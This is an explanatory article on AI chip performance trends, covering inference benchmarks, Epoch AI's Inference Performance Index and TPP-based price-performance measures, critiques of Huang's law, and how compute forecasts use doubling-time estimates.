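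Even independent tests show very large gains over Hopper. AgentPerf, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, measures how many coding agents a system can serve while meeting set targets for speed and response time. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, the GB300 supported 57.5 agents per GPU and the Hopper-based H200 supported 1.4, a ratio of 41. The ratio per megawatt was 24. The GB300's peak dense 16-bit speed is only 2.5 times the H200's, so memory, links between GPUs, 4-bit numbers and software must account for the rest of the gain.

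The industry consortium MLCommons runs another set of benchmarks, MLPerf. NVIDIA's figures for the new MLPerf Endpoints test give the details behind the November claim. When each user received at least 50 tokens per second, 32 Rubin GPUs produced a total of 41,414 tokens per second on 101 kilowatts, and 48 GB300 GPUs produced 2,210 on 60 kilowatts. Rubin's throughput was 11 times as high per kilowatt but 28 times as high per GPU, because each Rubin GPU accounts for two and a half times as much power. The Rubin results were provisional, pending verification by MLCommons.

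The GB300 system was handling 48 requests, one per GPU, while Rubin was handling 1,024. The GB300 system was therefore reading its weights for very few users at a time, which is the inefficient case in the memory calculation above. Rubin's throughput also varies widely with load. Nexithon Technologies cites 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 requests (32 per user) and 804 with five requests (161 per user), a 61-fold difference in total throughput on the same kind of system.

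### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index as an alternative to peak speed in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026). The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. It models a fixed set of agent workloads and expresses each chip's capacity as a multiple of the GB300's. Using the same workloads for every chip avoids comparing old chips on old tasks with new chips on new ones, but the results are model estimates and depend on the workloads chosen.

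Nexithon Technologies reports the index's main result, that a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed. At those ratios, and with Epoch AI's release dates for the two chips, inference capacity doubled every seven and a half months and 8-bit speed doubled every 2.2 years. On this kind of inference work, Nvidia's chips have therefore improved faster than even the strong version of Huang's law predicts. The 41-fold gap in AgentPerf suggests that the 25-fold estimate is not unreasonably high, although the two tests use different workloads.

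Larger groups of linked chips explain part of the factor of 25. In the index, a GB300 in a 72-GPU rack has 1.9 times the capacity of the same chip in an eight-GPU server. This leaves a factor of 13, which is five times what 8-bit speed can explain.

More memory can produce gains of this kind because the model's weights take up a fixed amount of space. A model with 800 billion parameters stored in four bits each takes up 400 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes, which leaves 240 for users' conversations. Eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs have 2,304, which leaves 1,904. Total memory is 3.6 times as large, but the space for conversations is nearly eight times as large. Newer chips also read memory faster and can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers.

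Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares the index of inference capacity with 8-bit compute across the world's stock of AI chips. In the year to mid-2026, the index grew 4.6 times and 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. Both figures include the chips that manufacturers added during the year, so neither is a growth rate for a single chip. Inference capacity per unit of 8-bit compute rose about 1.8 times, largely because newer chips made up more of the stock.

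Li expects the pace to slow, and the memory example suggests one reason. If memory grew by another factor of 3.6, the space left for conversations would grow by a factor of only 4.1, because the weights already fill less than a fifth of the total. Another eightfold gain would require models large enough to nearly fill today's systems, just as Kimi K3 is already too large for a server of eight H200s.

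## How compute forecasters measure and use the trend

Most forecasters care more about how much computing a dollar buys than about the speed of one chip. They usually measure this by price-performance, which is peak performance divided by purchase price. A chip that is twice as fast but costs twice as much doesn't let a company train a larger model on the same budget. Dividing by price also makes it less important whether performance is counted per die or per package, because the buyer of a two-die package pays for both dies.

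The computing available for a training run is roughly

budget × FLOP/s per dollar × seconds × utilisation

Epoch AI estimates the 2025 price of an H100 at $26,000, so $1 billion would buy about 38,000 of them, not counting servers and buildings. Running at 40% of their dense 16-bit peak, they would perform about 130 trillion trillion operations in 100 days. Epoch AI's interactive forecasting model similarly combines investment with price-performance to get "physical FLOP", then adjusts for better algorithms.

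Price-performance trends depend on the number format. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated that the price of a given amount of computing was falling tenfold every 17 years in 32-bit arithmetic, every 10 years in 16-bit, and every 5 years for 16-bit fused multiply-adds. Epoch AI later gave the five-year estimate little weight because it relied on only nine data points.

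### The 2022 study and its verdict on Huang's law

In 2022 Epoch AI merged two older datasets, creating a dataset of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021, and fitted exponential trends to the GPUs' FP32 speed per dollar.

| GPUs | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24 to 2.72 |
| 26 used in machine learning | 2.07 years | 1.54 to 3.13 |
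| 57 with the best price-performance in their month | 2.95 years | 2.54 to 3.52 |

Epoch AI considered a doubling time of about 2.5 years the most reliable estimate. The faster growth among machine learning GPUs could simply mean that laboratories had started buying better GPUs. Epoch AI interpreted Huang's law as a 25-fold increase in five years, or a doubling every 1.08 years, and called the law "strongly overstated".

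Over 15 years, Huang's rate gives a gain of about 15,600 times, while a doubling every 2.46 years gives about 70. One reader objected that the chart started the Huang line from the same point as the other trends, and that a different starting height would have made it fit better. This is a fair criticism of the chart, but moving a line up or down doesn't change its slope, and Huang's doubling time of 1.08 years is far outside the interval. A better test would have covered only the five years Huang described.

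Price explains little of the gap, since speed alone doubled every 2.31 years in the same dataset. More importantly, the two figures measure different work. Huang's 25-fold figure came from timing scientific programs, so it included better software, although Epoch AI described Huang's law as a claim about theoretical performance. The FP32 ratings left out software, tensor cores and shorter number formats. Epoch AI warned that some of its comparisons were "not quite comparable". It also found that 16-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.3 years across 91 GPUs, but this check left out tensor cores too.

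One of the study's authors later wrote that FP32 was the wrong measure for modern machine learning, and that the team had known this at the time. The author still thought most growth in training compute came from higher spending, but now believed effective hardware growth was probably faster than Moore's law. The 2022 finding therefore holds for FP32 speed per dollar, but the study did not test how quickly GPUs were improving at AI work.

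### Adding tensor cores and shorter numbers

Epoch AI's 2023 follow-up, which found that FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, also measured how much faster each of its 47 chips ran in newer number formats than in FP32. On tensor cores, the average chip was about 5 times as fast in TF32, 8 times in FP16 and 13 times in INT8. At the FP32 growth rate, those gains would have taken about 5, 7 and 8.5 years.

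These figures allow a rough check of the author's correction. Ten years of FP32 growth multiplies speed by 20. A developer who also switched from FP32 to FP16 on tensor cores during that decade gained another factor of 8, for a total of about 160, or a doubling every 1.4 years. That is faster than Moore's law but much slower than Huang's rate. The switch happens only once, so growth then falls back to the slower rate unless the developer can move to an even shorter format.

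The choice of number format can reverse a ranking. Among the chips in the follow-up, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer graphics card, had the best FP32 speed per dollar. In 4-bit integer arithmetic, Nvidia's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as many operations per dollar.

Counting operations in every new number format equally overstates progress. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises Huang's law for mixing formats from FP16 down to FP4, because shorter numbers can do less and cannot keep shrinking. The progress given by Huang's law is nearly double the paper's own estimate. A useful measure would therefore count the gains from tensor cores without treating a 4-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one.

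### The 2026 measure, step by step

Epoch AI's current measure starts with Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840 trillion bit-operations per second. In 8-bit arithmetic it is twice as fast, but each operation counts half as much, so the score is the same. In FP32 without tensor cores, it scores 67 × 32 = 2,144. TPP therefore counts the speedup from tensor cores but not the usual speedup from shorter number formats.

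Nvidia's thousandfold gain is 125-fold when measured in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. The K20X has a TPP of 3.95 × 32 = 126, and the H100 has a TPP of 15,840. The gain is eight times smaller in TPP because the metric leaves out the twofold gain from sparsity and the fourfold gain from going from 32 bits to 8. TPP doubled every 1.4 years between the two chips' release dates.

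The next step is to weight chips by sales. For each quarter, Epoch AI calculates

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

The sums cover 24 chips, including GPUs from Nvidia and AMD and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI converts spending into constant 2025 dollars using the consumer price index, so that general inflation doesn't hide part of the improvement.

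Because the average is weighted by spending, it rises only when buyers move to better chips. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers spent $19.6 billion on H100s and H200s, which offered 0.90 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. They spent $7.7 billion on the GB200, which offered 1.72 times as much. The average was 1.13. A year later, buyers had almost stopped buying the older chips. The average for the H100 line, GB200 and GB300 together was then 2.13, although the GB200's figure had barely changed.

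Across all 24 chips, performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Because growth was so uneven, the average rate depends on how one calculates it. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the first and last quarters, or about 40% a year, which means it doubled about every two years. The fitted rate is higher because a trend line gives more weight to changes near the middle of the period than at the ends. More importantly, the data cover only one major change of chip generation.

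A longer comparison gives some support to the 1.7-year figure. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 at 5.5 times the inflation-adjusted price, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold in nine years, doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per package doubled about every 1.2 years, which is close to the strong version of Huang's law, but buyers paid for much of that gain through higher prices.

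Epoch AI measured its earlier estimates differently, so the 49% is not evidence that progress has sped up since then. When it introduced its hardware database, Epoch AI estimated that the cost-effectiveness of leading chips improved 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years. In an earlier price comparison, it included each GPU's share of an eight-GPU server and adjusted for inflation with an index of data-industry prices. The 2026 measure uses only the price of the chip or module, and covers what people bought instead of only the leading models.

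TPP rates a chip by its best-performing number format, even if the developer uses another. It therefore probably overstates the GB300's performance in 16-bit training, since the chip is strongest in 4-bit arithmetic. TPP is also based on peak speed, so it leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI tries to capture these in its Inference Performance Index.

The prices are not fully comparable either, because Epoch AI uses sale prices for Nvidia's chips but uses what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners for theirs. This is one reason Google's TPU v6e appears to offer nearly six times as much performance per dollar as an H100. If Google built more TPUs and bought fewer Nvidia chips, average performance per dollar would rise even if no chip improved.

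### Hardware trends inside larger forecasts

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when developers could afford the computing needed for transformative AI. Cotra assumed that computing per dollar would double about every 2.5 years around 2025, faster than the three to four years the report gave for 2008 to 2018. Epoch AI's 2022 study also found a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

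Hardware was a smaller source of error than algorithms in Cotra's forecast. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra came close on spending and computing per dollar, but expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year when the actual figure was about 200%. Correcting the algorithmic estimate raises the yearly growth factor by about 130%, compared with about 13% for replacing a 2.5-year hardware doubling with a 1.7-year one.

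Also in 2022, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimated where the hardware trend would end. Its model relates GPU speed to transistor size and the number of cores. It assumes that transistors stop shrinking at about 0.7 nanometres, and that the number of cores can keep growing until each core has the minimum number of transistors it needs to work. The model predicts that GPU performance will plateau between 2027 and 2035, at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP32.

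Later chips have already passed the top of that range, but only in lower-precision formats. The H100 reaches 1,980 trillion operations per second in dense 8-bit arithmetic, and Blackwell Ultra reaches 2,500 trillion in 16-bit. These figures rely on tensor cores, which the projection excludes, so they don't refute it. In FP32 without tensor cores, Nvidia's L40 reaches about 90 trillion, just below the bottom of the range. The forecast may still prove right about FP32, but as a ceiling on AI performance it would have been wrong almost immediately.

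More recent forecasts split growth in computing into better chips and more chips. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) projected that the world's stock of AI computing would grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year until the end of 2027. More efficient chips would contribute a factor of 1.35 and higher production a factor of 1.65.

Dean took the annual growth factor of 1.35 from Epoch AI. It corresponds to FP32 speed per chip doubling every 2.3 years. As a check, Dean compared the H100 with Nvidia's planned Rubin GPU and expected 16-bit speed to rise sixfold in three years. But Rubin would also have about 2.4 times as much silicon, which Dean had already counted under production. Dividing six by 2.4 leaves a 2.5-fold increase over three years, or about 1.35 times a year. The agreement is reassuring but partly luck, because the first figure is for FP32 speed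 per chip and the second is for 16-bit speed per unit of chip area.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers large computer systems built between 2019 and early 2025. The 16-bit speed of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with the number of chips and the speed per chip each growing by a factor of 1.6. The FP16 speed of AI chips in general grew more slowly, by a factor of 1.38 a year. Pilz and colleagues think speed per chip grew faster in the leading systems because those systems use the leading chips.

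The hardware cost of these systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. Dividing the 2.5-fold yearly growth in speed by that factor gives a 1.3-fold yearly gain in speed per dollar, or a doubling roughly every 2.5 years. This is again close to Cotra's assumption, and much slower than the growth in speed per chip.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. If performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.49 a year, spending must have grown by a factor of about 1.7. This figure is approximate because the 1.49 covers 2023 to 2025.

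| Source | What is growing | Total per year | Better chips | More chips or money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | World stock of AI computing | 2.25 times | 1.35, per unit of chip area | 1.65, chip area made |
| Pilz and colleagues | Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5 times | 1.6, per chip | 1.6, number of chips |
| Epoch AI | Computing power sold per quarter | 2.5 times | 1.49, per dollar | About 1.7, spending |

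The factors for better chips are not interchangeable. For example, Pilz and colleagues' 1.6 and Dean's growth in chip area both include the second die in a package, so multiplying them would count that die twice.

Growth in sales also differs from growth in the total stock. Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge in sales after ChatGPT. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, projects that growth in world computing will slow from about 2.2 times a year to 1.25 by 2031, mainly because of limited capacity in lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon.

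Where electricity is the main limit, forecasters need performance per watt instead. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI's and Anthropic's power capacity will grow 2.5 to 3 times in a year. It estimates that this implies about four times as much computing, which requires computing per watt to rise by a third or more in that year. Replacing H100s with Blackwell Ultra chips would raise dense 16-bit speed per watt by only about a quarter, so the rest must come from other changes, such as retiring older chips or adding newer ones.

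### Ten years at each rate

Suppose a company spends the same amount on chips every year, after inflation. At Huang's rate of 25 times in five years, its money would buy 25 × 25 = 625 times as much computing after a decade. It would buy 2^(10/1.7), or 59, times as much with a doubling every 1.7 years, and 17 times as much with the 2.46-year doubling time from the 2022 study. Using Huang's figure this way assumes that chip prices stay constant, but they have changed.

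The choice matters less if spending is also growing quickly. The last two columns of this table show how long yearly purchases of computing would take to grow a thousandfold.

| Assumed hardware trend | Gain per dollar in 10 years | Years to 1,000 times, constant spending | Years to 1,000 times, spending doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 times in 5 years | 625 times | 10.7 | 5.2 |
| Doubling every 1.7 years | 59 times | 16.9 | 6.3 |
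| Doubling every 2.46 years | 17 times | 24.5 | 7.1 |

The fastest and slowest hardware trends reach the same milestone almost 14 years apart if spending stays constant, but only about two years apart if spending doubles every year. The rate of hardware improvement therefore matters most to forecasts that extend beyond the current investment boom.

Even forecasters who accept the 2026 measure have to work with a wide range. Its 90% interval of 36% to 66% a year would compound to a gain of between 22 and 159 times over a decade. That interval reflects only the scatter in 12 quarters of data and does not account for a change in the trend.
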